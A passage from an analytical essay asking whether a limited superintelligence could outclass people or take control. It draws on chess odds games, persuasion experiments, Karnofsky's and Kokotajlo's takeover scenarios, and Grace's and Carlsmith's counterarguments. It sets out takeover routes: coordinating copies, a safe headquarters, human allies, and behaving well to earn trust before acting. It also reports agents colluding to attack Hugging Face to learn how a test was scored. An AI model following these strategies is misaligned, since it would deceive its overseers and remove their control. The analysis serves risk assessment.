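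| Share of the project spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | Speed-up if thinking is 1,000 times faster | Most that faster thinking could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 times | 1.25 times | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times | 5 times |
| 99% | 9 times | 91 times | 100 times |

In the ten-month project, most of the gain comes from the first tenfold increase in thinking speed. After that, cutting the experiments from two months to one would help more than any further increase. Vaccines are a more extreme case. A commenter in the pinball discussion notes that people can design an mRNA vaccine in two days but may need a year or more to test, manufacture and approve it, so instant thought would save only two days.

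The table assumes that the slow steps stay as they are. Amodei expects intelligence to get around many of them eventually, for example by speeding up the construction of a bigger collider, or by finding ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals. He thinks that many more talented researchers could make the most important discoveries in biology at least ten times as often. His best example is CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system that biologists had known about since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use to edit genes. The delay suggests that insight was scarce, although researchers also needed some of those years to find out how CRISPR worked. Amodei also runs a company that sells AI, so his estimate of what more intelligence would add is not disinterested.

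Some readers think even Amodei overstates the bottlenecks. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of his essay, one reader asks how anybody could be confident that there is no way to speed up most of them. Nobody can be confident of that, but finding a way also takes time. A superintelligence restricted to one data centre would have to persuade people to build its new instruments before it could use them.

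### What happened when coding became faster

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because AI has sped up one part of the work much more than the rest. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that write code alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

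Much less of this reached users. The number of projects rose by 50% and releases by 30%. In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose but total usage did not. Eastwood, in the MIT Sloan School of Management article *AI boosts worker productivity*, reports that human work such as reviewing changes and launching the product held back the later stages. Eastwood adds that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the agents that work alone, because these agents can't release software themselves, so the 180% and the 30% don't cover quite the same tools.

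Demirer and colleagues put the "elasticity of substitution" between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. At zero, extra AI effort adds nothing unless human effort also increases, and at higher values AI can more easily stand in for human effort. With an elasticity of 0.25, in the formula economists usually use, unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26% if human effort stayed the same and the two were weighted equally. Even if AI's weight were 80%, the increase would be at most 71%.

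These figures describe programmers whose colleagues still reviewed and released software much as before. A superintelligence could do the reviewing too, so the ceiling would rise as soon as people let it do so. The app-store result may last longer, because people have limited time to use apps, however many new ones appear.

### Are people with good tools already near the limit?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will far surpass people at relatively few real-world tasks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI with people who use AI. Modern humans have almost the same brains as their ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better tools and more knowledge, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is another such tool.

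Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines far outplay people at chess, where a human partner adds almost nothing to the computer. But they attribute this to speed, which they say matters in few other jobs. Where it does matter, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic systems for the fast parts, and people stay in charge of the whole. Many other tasks have a large "irreducible error", mistakes that nobody could avoid because the outcome is partly random. Narayanan and Kapoor think people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

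Irreducible error can leave a perfect forecaster with little advantage over a mediocre one. Suppose a candidate really has a 70% chance of winning, and the penalty for a forecast is the square of its distance from the result, counted as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A perfect forecaster says 70% and expects a penalty of 0.21, only 0.01 less than a mediocre one who says 60%. But if better reasoning about the same polls could justify saying 95%, most of the 0.21 was avoidable.

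The central question is therefore how much error is avoidable, and a long plateau in human performance doesn't settle it. According to *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, people had been stuck at about 40% accuracy in predicting protein shapes before the program AlphaFold reached about 90%. A lack of speed had not held them back. Someone could easily have mistaken 40% for the limit. However, AlphaFold is a tool that biologists use, so Narayanan and Kapoor could count its success as a human one.

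The reply's objection is that this makes the claim true by definition, since any improvement in AI also improves "people with AI". This is the strongest argument against the claim when the question is who stays in control. People can count an AI as their tool only if it does what they want. If the most capable system is the one they are trying to control, they have to rely on weaker ones to do it.

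The reply also claims that evidence is already refuting both predictions. It cites a projection by the Forecasting Research Institute that language models will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. But the prediction was that AI would not do *much better* than them, so matching them wouldn't refute it. On persuasion, the reply cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than people in one-on-one debates. People lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, so this doesn't test whether AI can get them to harm themselves. The reply also mentions suicides linked to conversations with chatbots. These are much closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, but they don't show whether a human manipulator would have been less effective.

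Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and different dynamics. That omission is a large gap in any argument that people with tools could hold their own in a struggle for power.

### Limits that leave the gap intact

A limit on how well a task can be done protects people from being outclassed only if they already perform close to that limit. No machine can beat a careful player at tic-tac-toe, and none could reliably forecast the weather for a battle three months away. In contests that depend on such tasks, a superintelligence would have little advantage over us.

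People can also have an advantage in access to the physical world, at least for a while, because they own the laboratories, telescopes and factories. A system without any of these has to ask people for what it needs. Human laws would slow an AI that obeyed them, but an AI willing to break them might move faster than its law-abiding opponents.

Most of the other limits apply equally to humans and machines. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* points out that if chaos kept greater intelligence from bringing greater power, humans could not have become far more powerful than other animals in the same chaotic world. The speed of light, the loss of historical records and the need for experiments also constrain people as much as machines. As a commenter in the pinball discussion noted, an AI doesn't have to overcome physical limits to outclass humans.

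Suppose each experiment in a line of research takes a month, whoever runs it, because the cells need that long to grow. A human team needs twenty experiments, one after another, to find a treatment. A better scientist who chooses each experiment more cleverly needs only five, and so finishes in five months instead of twenty.

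## What do contests between people and stronger machines show?

A cleverer scientist with one laboratory might still lose a race to rivals who have fifty. Chess players have long set skill against resources in a similar way. A strong player who wants a fair game with a weaker one can give "odds" by starting without a piece. A queen is usually counted as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, so a full side is worth 39 points, not counting the king. A player who gives queen odds starts with 30.

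Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, put a number on skill. They predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as half, a player rated *A* can expect this score against a player rated *B*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

Two players with equal ratings each expect to score 0.5 points per game. A 200-point lead raises the higher-rated player's expected score to 0.76, and a 400-point lead raises it to 0.91. The formula can also be used to estimate a rating from results. A player who scores a share *s* of the points against opponents with an average rating of *R* has performed at a rating of *R* + 400 × log10(*s*/(1 − *s*)). Researchers have since used the scale to measure how well weak overseers check stronger AI systems.

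### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess programs, with several handicaps. titotal was rated about 1100, Stockfish about 3549, and Magnus Carlsen, the best human player, 2853. With equal material, the Elo formula gives titotal an expected score of about one point per 1.3 million games.

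With an extra queen, titotal won nine games out of ten and lost the other by blundering the queen away. titotal avoided risks and swapped pieces at every opportunity. At the start, titotal had 39 points of material to Stockfish's 30, or 30% more. Once both sides had swapped their bishops and knights, the count was 27 to 18, or 50% more, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with. Giving Stockfish more time and a deeper search made no difference.

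Other odds were harder. When Stockfish started without its two bishops, titotal lost two games and won two. When Stockfish started without a rook, titotal lost about 20 games before the first draw and needed about 30 more for the first win. A rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game, so titotal in effect played the opening on equal terms and had lost most of the lead by the time the extra rook came into play. When Stockfish started without a knight, titotal lost every game.

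Under the formula, these results give Stockfish a rating of roughly 1780 without a rook and 720 without a queen. Playing without the queen lowered its rating by about 2,800 points. That figure holds only for this opponent, because a handicap is worth more to a player who knows how to use it. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that a knight is worth about 1,000 points among international masters (the title below grandmaster), 600 in games against his own students and perhaps 50 among eight-year-olds.

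titotal's conclusion for AI was that no amount of intelligence guarantees victory over a large enough advantage in resources. That is true, but Stockfish was a poor choice of opponent for finding out how large the advantage has to be.

### Programs that expect mistakes

A standard chess program looks for the move that leaves it best off after the opponent's best reply. This works well in an even game. When the program is a queen down, nearly every move loses against perfect play, so this method gives it little basis for choosing between them. Suppose a quiet move wins 5% of games against human opponents, while a trap wins 40% because many people miss the only good reply. If that reply leaves the program slightly worse off than the quiet move would, the program chooses the quiet move because its search assumes perfect replies.

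Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, tested how search length affects the open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero (Leela) at queen odds, where Leela starts without its queen. With its ordinary search, Leela won 23% of games against a fixed opponent when it examined 100 positions per move and 35% when it examined 800. At 20,000 positions it won only 25%, because the longer search found good replies that the opponent would have missed. Joshi's alternative stops refining its estimate of the opponent's replies after a short search but keeps searching deeply for Leela's own moves. With this method, Leela won 37%, 58% and 82% of games at the same three search lengths, and it gained about 150 Elo points against people online.

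The people who run Leela's odds programs also trained them against humanlike opponents. Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, describes training on knight-odds games against a program that imitates strong human players. Kaufman, who runs the programs on his home computers, says in the forum thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that training a new version takes 100,000 to 500,000 such games. The network in training always plays the side with the missing piece, so it learns which good moves people tend to overlook. One of the early imitations was Maia, a program trained only on human games. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, report that it predicts a person's exact move up to 53% of the time, against about 38% for Stockfish.

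At knight odds, the retrained Leela won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds per move. An older program, Komodo Dragon, had won 3, drawn 8 and lost 10 in three matches against grandmasters at the same odds. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, lost a 16-game knight-odds match to Leela 14 to 2. Players in the world's top 50 had done worse, scoring only 4% in 80 earlier games, according to Kaufman's *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*. At rook odds, Nakamura lost 9.5 to 4.5, Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

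Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) puts the program's strength without a queen at 2000 to 2700 on the scale of Lichess, the site where it plays, depending on the time limit. titotal's best rating on that site was 1600. Even at 2000, the rating formula gives Leela an expected score of 91% against a 1600 player. That is about what titotal scored against Stockfish with the same extra queen, so a model of the opponent's weaknesses was enough to reverse the result.

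However, ratings from casual games probably overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a LessWrong post that charts such games, suggests that people move on once they start winning and play too fast because Leela does. A commenter adds that people may resign early when they can easily get a rematch.

### What time to think is worth

Games for prize money are better evidence. In November 2025, 19 players played Leela at a chess club in Jerusalem at classical speed, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* compares the 31 games at rook odds with Leela's blitz games at the same odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50. Most of the blitz games allowed three minutes each plus two seconds per move. Both performance ratings come from the formula.

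| | Blitz | Classical |
|---|---|---|
| Leela's wins, draws and losses | 39, 11, 9 | 18, 8, 5 |
| Points | 44.5 out of 59 | 22 out of 31 |
| Share of the points, *s* | 0.754 | 0.710 |
| 400 × log10(*s*/(1 − *s*)) | 195 | 155 |
| Average rating of opponents | 2714 | 2166 |
| Leela's performance | 2909 | 2321 |

Leela without a rook performed above Carlsen's rating in blitz but like a strong club master in classical games. It moved at blitz speed in both, so only the people had more time to think in the classical games. The two performances differ by 588 rating points, and a player with that advantage over an opponent is expected to score 97% against them.

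Time explains only part of the gap. With so few games, chance could move it by about 140 points either way. The opponents were also different people, and 12 of the 17 who played at rook odds in Jerusalem were between 12 and 23 years old, an age at which ratings often lag behind ability. Against titled players, Leela's performance rating was 2417, which would narrow the gap to about 490 points. The gap is still hundreds of points however it is measured, and by Leela Chess Zero's rough estimate of 70 Elo points per point of material, even 490 points are worth more than a rook.

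Time did not make winning easy, though. Every human winner in Jerusalem played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost despite scoring over 90%. Leela kept the position complicated until its opponent made a serious mistake, then usually won through a series of smaller mistakes.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize that Kaufman offered in March 2026 to the first titled player to beat Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent without a knight. With three minutes per player and no extra time per move, Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so Kaufman added one second per move. Several grandmasters still failed. Jeffery Xiong, who is rated over 2700 at blitz, lost more games than he won on his first day but took the prize with a total score of 20 to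 14. A second challenge, at odds of two knights, opened on 21 March, and Kaufman expected only a player of Xiong's class to win it.

The chess programmer Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, objected that blitz proves nothing because people make "dumb errors of blindness" at that speed. Kaufman agreed that the programs would perform several hundred points worse in long games. But blitz results are still relevant, because a system that thinks faster than people would presumably try to keep them short of time.

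Leela also loses when the odds against it are large enough. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in total, faced Leela without its bishops and knights and won after nine games and about 40 minutes. Like titotal, the commenter swapped pieces whenever possible, until Leela had so few possible moves that a near-beginner could check each one for danger.

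### Dividing up a fixed budget

Chess is unusually well suited to machine calculation, but in the Colonel Blotto game, players must guess how others will divide their forces. Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues ran a version of it in *Not Yet* (2026), in which two candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match. Both choose once, in secret. An even split of 11 trips per state loses to a plan that abandons four states and sends 20 trips to each of the other five, which in turn loses to other plans.

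In the third and most balanced tournament, 207 plans from people and 207 from AI models all played one another. People took all the top ten places and won an average of 4.63 states per match, against 4.37 for the models. The best human plans put most of their trips into about five states and a few into the rest. The models more often spread their trips almost evenly and overused a small set of numbers such as 11.

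The paper's subtitle, "Humans outperform LLMs", is too broad, because the 26 models varied widely, from leading systems of 2025 to Llama versions small enough to run on a phone. Based on the published scores, the average human plan earned about 238 of a possible 413 points, and the average AI plan about 175. But the four best models comfortably beat the human average: Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294, Grok 4 291, GPT-5 277 and OpenAI's o3 268. None of their 36 plans reached the top ten, though. The models answered a single prompt, with no practice rounds or feedback, and all of them were at least a generation old when the results appeared in May 2026.

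Blotto also limits a stronger player's advantage. When both sides have equal budgets, a player who chose among plans at random in exactly the right proportions would win at least half of the matches on average against any opponent, even a superintelligence. But people are bad at behaving randomly, and a machine that could predict their habits could win more often.

### Arguing against experts

Persuasion is closer to a struggle for power, since a system without a body has to act through people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), a study from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either a human or an AI persuader without being told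 which, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic. The AI persuaders ran on models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

The human persuaders were experienced and had strong incentives. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. They earned a bonus for each conversation based on how persuasive they were, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 fundraising conversations in their careers.

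| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers chosen at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row comes from a single experiment, while the others pool three. Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Afterwards they included about 54% more factual claims, but the gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments outperformed the AI once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for chance.

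In a fourth experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI by 21.3 pence.

The most useful result for judging a limited system came from slowing the AI down. It normally replied almost at once with about 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The AI's advantage seems to have come from quantity, so a limit on speed could remove it. But the slowed AI was still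 following instructions to persuade by supplying information, and a strategy better suited to short messages might have kept it ahead.

These results bear on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI moved opinions about 50% further than the debaters did, so trained people were not near the limit in this kind of conversation. But people who gave a few pence to charity were hardly acting against their own interests. The effects also faded. After 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' was too small to detect. Everyone in the study had also agreed to take part for pay. Outside a study, most conversations would be harder for an AI to start and easier for people to leave.

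### From the board to the world

Leela's success depended on practice against imitations of its opponents. An AI planning to take power couldn't rehearse a takeover hundreds of thousands of times, and if people caught it after a failed attempt, they might not let it try again. However, it could learn a great deal about people from ordinary work, and chatbots practise persuading people every day. In a real contest, a capable system's knowledge of its opponents' weaknesses would probably be closer to Leela's than to Stockfish's.

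Both chess players can see the whole board. titotal knew exactly how big an advantage the extra queen gave the human side and could plan exchanges around it. People might not know a contest with an AI had begun. A reader of titotal's essay objected that detecting deceit is itself a battle of brains. Secrecy can also work against the machine, since a confined AI may not know how people are monitoring it.

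A chess player who starts without a rook also cannot gain resources from outside the game, whereas an AI might be able to acquire hardware, invent a weapon or win over some of its opponents. titotal accepts that these possibilities all favour the more intelligent side. Historical conquests by small forces also suggest that the AI could overcome a disadvantage. But humanity's starting advantage could be far larger than an extra queen. titotal imagines an AI that people discover early, while it still depends on them for electricity and all the world's armies are against it. Those armies would help only if they could act in time, whereas titotal's extra rook was available from the start of the game.

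People playing for Kaufman's prize were not allowed to use a computer, because anyone with Stockfish's help would have won it easily. No such rule exists outside chess, and titotal suggests that people working with a weaker AI they can control might defeat a much stronger one they can't. But they would also need to know whether they could trust the weaker AI, which isn't a problem with Stockfish.

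Chess also forces each player to move before the clock runs out, whereas people can often refuse to deal with an AI at all, just as those in the persuasion study could end the conversation after two exchanges. People may not need to win, either, because a draw could be as good as a win if they already have control and only want to keep it. Challengers in March found draws fairly easy to get, because Leela usually let them repeat moves while it was still behind. In Jerusalem, players with an extra rook avoided defeat in 13 of 31 games.

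To keep control of a superintelligent AI, humans would have to keep avoiding defeat, whereas a chess player who loses can start another game. Someone who wins 90% of games, as titotal did with an extra queen, has only a 35% chance of winning ten in a row.

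## Could a limited superintelligence take control against human resistance?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, thinks AI systems could defeat humanity through numbers and coordination, even if they were no cleverer than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines AI systems about as capable as skilled remote workers that, for some reason, all try to overthrow humanity. By "defeat" he means killing, enslaving or imprisoning everyone.

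Training a model takes far more computing than running it, and Karnofsky's numbers depend on this difference. He assumes that the first human-level system takes 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations per second to run. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of running time. Whoever trained the system could use the same amount of computing to run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on it, until there were billions of them.

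A system of limited scale might not come close to this. Running 300 million copies for a year would take about 14 times the peak output of Colossus 2. Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 is also at the bottom of Bostrom's range for the brain. At the top of that range, the same computing power would run only about 300,000 copies. A limited superintelligence might have to make up for having fewer copies by thinking better.

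### A shared aim, a safe place and enough time

Karnofsky says he assumes that the copies share an aim, and he suggests in a footnote that they could coordinate by email. The assumption matters most for his reply to people who expect a balance of power, in which many companies and governments have AI and no single system can overpower the rest. Karnofsky answers that this won't help if the AI systems side with one another against humans. That is true, but systems built by rivals for different purposes may have no reason to do so.

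By July 2025 he was putting more weight on this difficulty. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would be coordination problems, for example between AI systems at different companies. He also thought that AI systems at responsible companies could help catch and counter rogue ones. But he still expected people to be in deep trouble if nearly all AI systems were trying to take over, even for different reasons.

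Agents can cooperate without anyone planning it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, communicated with one another during a test in July. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

This was far from a takeover. The agents were trying to get a passing score, so they had no reason to keep power after the test, and their activity declined after many of their runs ended. But some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. This makes a common aim among separately launched agents more plausible than it was when Karnofsky wrote his essay, at least when all the agents are given the same kind of task.

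The copies would also need somewhere to run, and people can switch off a company's servers. Karnofsky therefore thinks a rebellion would need what he calls a headquarters, where AI systems could operate without risk of being shut down. Human allies might buy or rent it for them because they were paid, were threatened, or expected better treatment from the winning side. Once the headquarters was strong enough, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack small, well-armed countries.

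Keeping an AI on very little hardware does not necessarily solve this problem. If people deliberately ran only a few human-level systems, the world would be full of computers that could run many more. Karnofsky describes this situation with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A system that escaped could multiply quickly because it would face little competition for those computers.

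Finally, the copies would need time before people noticed. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he points out that populations can go from grumbling to open revolt very quickly once they see a chance of winning. AI systems would have good reason to behave until they saw such a chance.

A plan is harder to keep secret when more copies know about it. If each of a million copies independently had a one-in-a-million chance per day of giving the plan away, the chance that at least one would do so on the first day would be 63%. Copies of one model don't behave independently, so the real figure could be much lower if they are all equally disciplined. But a conspiracy of a million still has far more ways to go wrong than one of ten, and Karnofsky's argument relies on the AI systems having a million copies.

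### Why humans dominate other apes

A common argument for expecting a cleverer AI to win is that humans dominate chimpanzees because we are more intelligent, so something more intelligent than humans would dominate us. *Limits to Learning* rejects the premise that intelligence explains human dominance. Drawing on anthropologist Joseph Henrich's 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, it attributes human power to imitation. People copy what earlier generations worked out, add a little and pass it on. European explorers starved in parts of the Arctic where the Inuit lived well, because the explorers had not learned how to build igloos, hunt the local animals or make the right clothes.

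The essay goes too far when it puts the difference in individual intelligence between chimpanzees and humans at "small to none", because it also says that evolution adapted human brains to absorb culture quickly, which is a difference between individuals. But a single clever person without a society can do very little. Katja Grace of AI Impacts makes the same point with two imaginary people. Alice, a Stone Age genius, may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average American of this century, can order drinks from across the ocean.

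Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, concludes that we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat smarter than a person to do what a whole society does. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, perhaps the most gifted mathematician of his time, worked on it.

AI already uses what humanity has accumulated, since language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Grace thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at extracting what is useful from it, and at coordinating. But some knowledge isn't written down. People pick up habits by working alongside others, and a factory reflects decisions that its present owner couldn't explain. Much of Bob's power also comes from his place in society. He has a job, a bank account and legal rights, and people can decide whether to give an AI any of these.

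The comparison with apes is weaker than it looks, because chimpanzees never had access to human knowledge, while people and AI would start with the same knowledge. To pull far ahead, an AI would have to add to that knowledge faster than humanity does and keep the additions to itself. One copy could hardly do that, however clever it was, for the same reason that Alice could not build a power station. Many copies that pooled what they learned might. In this respect, limiting the number of copies, or what they can share, would protect people more than we would expect if we thought of intelligence as belonging to a single mind.

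*Limits to Learning* adds that an AI could not take over the world on its first attempt, because it could not practise beforehand as game-playing programs do. But it could study the many coups, frauds and wars described in history books. Francisco Pizarro's plan for conquering the Incas closely resembled what Hernán Cortés had done to the Aztecs about a decade earlier.

### Small forces that conquered empires

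In *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, argued that an AI could take over without having more power than the rest of the world combined. His examples include Hernán Cortés and Afonso de Albuquerque. When Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, he had about a thousandth as many soldiers as the Aztec capital. Afonso set out to seize the key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, and had done so by 1513.

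The invaders' better technology didn't make them invincible. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo notes that their guns took two minutes to reload and that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour. He doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He thinks they would have lacked the skill in strategy and diplomacy that the Spanish and Portuguese had gained from earlier conquests. In his view, a military takeover mostly consists of persuading people to obey you, and an invader can start small because each victory brings in allies for the next battle.

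Readers of Kokotajlo's original essay objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Smallpox and other illnesses from Europe killed a large part of the population of the Americas and left its governments in chaos. Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success. He also thought it could have cut the strength of the American empires by 90% at most, which would still have left Cortés facing odds of about a hundred to one. One critic thought a society that loses 90% of its people loses far more than 90% of its power, because too few people are left to give orders or carry them out. Kokotajlo at first conceded that the lesson might hold only in times of disruption, but he withdrew the concession after reading three histories of the conquests.

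The role of local allies matters more. According to the discussion that followed Kokotajlo's talk, natives made up 98% of Cortés's army, or 49 for every Spaniard. Many of the peoples of Mexico hated the Aztecs, and some went looking for allies against them. After the conquest, the Spanish ruled largely through existing local elites and collected tribute as the Aztecs had. So a large coalition defeated the empire, and the few hundred Spaniards in it ended up in charge.

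That makes the precedent more relevant to AI, which might begin with no army. Kokotajlo imagines a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, after which the advisers turn out to be the real rulers. An AI wouldn't have to defeat a united humanity if it could make itself indispensable to one side of a human conflict. But it would still need many people's help. Cortés's allies didn't know what Spanish rule would mean, whereas people today have read about AI takeovers for decades and might be more careful.

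The examples are also all successes. Asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas and died, often of starvation, and said that Cortés and Pizarro had nearly done the same. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico eight years later. Kokotajlo argues that he hasn't left out many failures against comparable targets, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. He also found Afonso by predicting that a third case would exist and then looking for one, but a search for conquerors misses those who tried and failed.

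The conquests therefore show that a small force can defeat a much larger society, but not how often it would. An AI considering an attempt would care a great deal about the odds. The Aztecs had less reason to take comfort in the failure of most expeditions, because they had to survive every one.

### Tools, trust and the value of being clever

Kokotajlo's invaders had only a modest advantage in skill. Grace doubts that even a large advantage in intelligence would be decisive, partly because, like Narayanan and Kapoor, she compares AI agents with people who have good AI tools. In 2022, an AI agent that made pictures would have been far faster than an artist of 2015, but hardly faster than a person using the image generators available in 2022. Grace accepts that tools are clumsier to use than built-in abilities. Someone who can multiply large numbers in her head will do so more often than someone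 who needs a calculator, but for something as important as buying a house, both will get the right answer.

The best reply is that a struggle for control isn't much like buying a house. Grace herself expects agents to keep a real advantage in fast-changing situations, and she allows that some of their abilities may not be available as tools. In the Cold Takes scenario, the AI systems that people turn to for help are part of the rebellion.

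Grace also thinks distrust would hold AI back. Employers don't know what an AI's values are or how it will behave in a new situation. Where trust matters, they may prefer a slightly less capable combination of people and simpler software. This argument is strongest when the AI is only a little better than the alternatives, since a company that could double its profits by using it might accept the risk.

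Karnofsky replies that an untrustworthy AI can earn trust by waiting. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he suggested that its best strategy might be to do nothing wrong. If it is helpful and honest for long enough, people will put it in charge of more and more of their affairs, and by the time it acts they will depend on it for everything. Until then, people would have almost no bad behaviour to learn from.

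But the reply leaves out a risk of waiting. Companies replace their leading models every few months, and retraining may change a model's goals. A system that plans to act in five years has to expect its successors to share its goals. Otherwise, it would be giving up whatever it could gain now for the benefit of a model with different goals.

Grace's broadest objection is that intelligence is only one of many advantages. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and she knows of no reason why intelligence should eventually outweigh them all. For example, elephants are more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them. Among humans, people with an IQ of 130 earn perhaps $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world.

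Grace responds to the objection that people are too similar in intelligence for us to learn much about something far beyond them by comparing them with each other. In chess, by her rough figures, the best and worst human players are about 2,000 Elo points apart, while an amateur is between 400 and 2,800 points better than someone who moves at random. Human abilities can therefore cover a large part of the range of skill.

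A stronger answer is that intelligence partly produces the other advantages. A system that exceeded people in social skill, as Bostrom's definition requires, would be better at making allies and seeming trustworthy. Mensa members have no such advantage over politicians. Earnings also measure success within a legal system that protects less clever people's property, and an AI attempting a takeover would be trying to overturn that system. Still, Grace is right that an AI would start without most of these other advantages, and even a brilliant one may stay poor if its owners keep the money it earns.

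She also points out that the usual argument for disaster seems to apply to companies. A large company pursues goals that differ from humanity's and can do far more than any individual, yet companies haven't taken over the world. The best reply is that companies are made of people, who can resign, talk to journalists or refuse an order. A company whose staff were all copies of one AI would lack that safeguard.

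### When is a takeover worth attempting?

Grace's last point is that ruling the universe would make most of her goals, including finding romance, slightly easier to achieve, but taking it over is so difficult that it never makes sense as a step towards any of them. Whether the same would be true for an AI depends on numbers missing from the usual arguments.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes how those numbers fit together in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. He sorts the conditions for a deliberate, rational takeover attempt into three groups:

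- Agency. The AI must be able to make plans, act on them consistently and consider takeover among its options.
- Goals. It must care about outcomes in the world, over a long enough period for a takeover to pay off. An AI that only wants to deliver coffee within five minutes has no use for a takeover that lasts longer than that.
- Incentives. Taking over must look better to the AI than its alternatives. This depends on its chance of success, how much it would value the result, how it feels about the steps required, how bad failure would be, and how well it could do by cooperating.

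In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith (2025) expects the first two groups of conditions to arise by default because people want AI systems that can carry out long projects. He is much less certain about the incentives.

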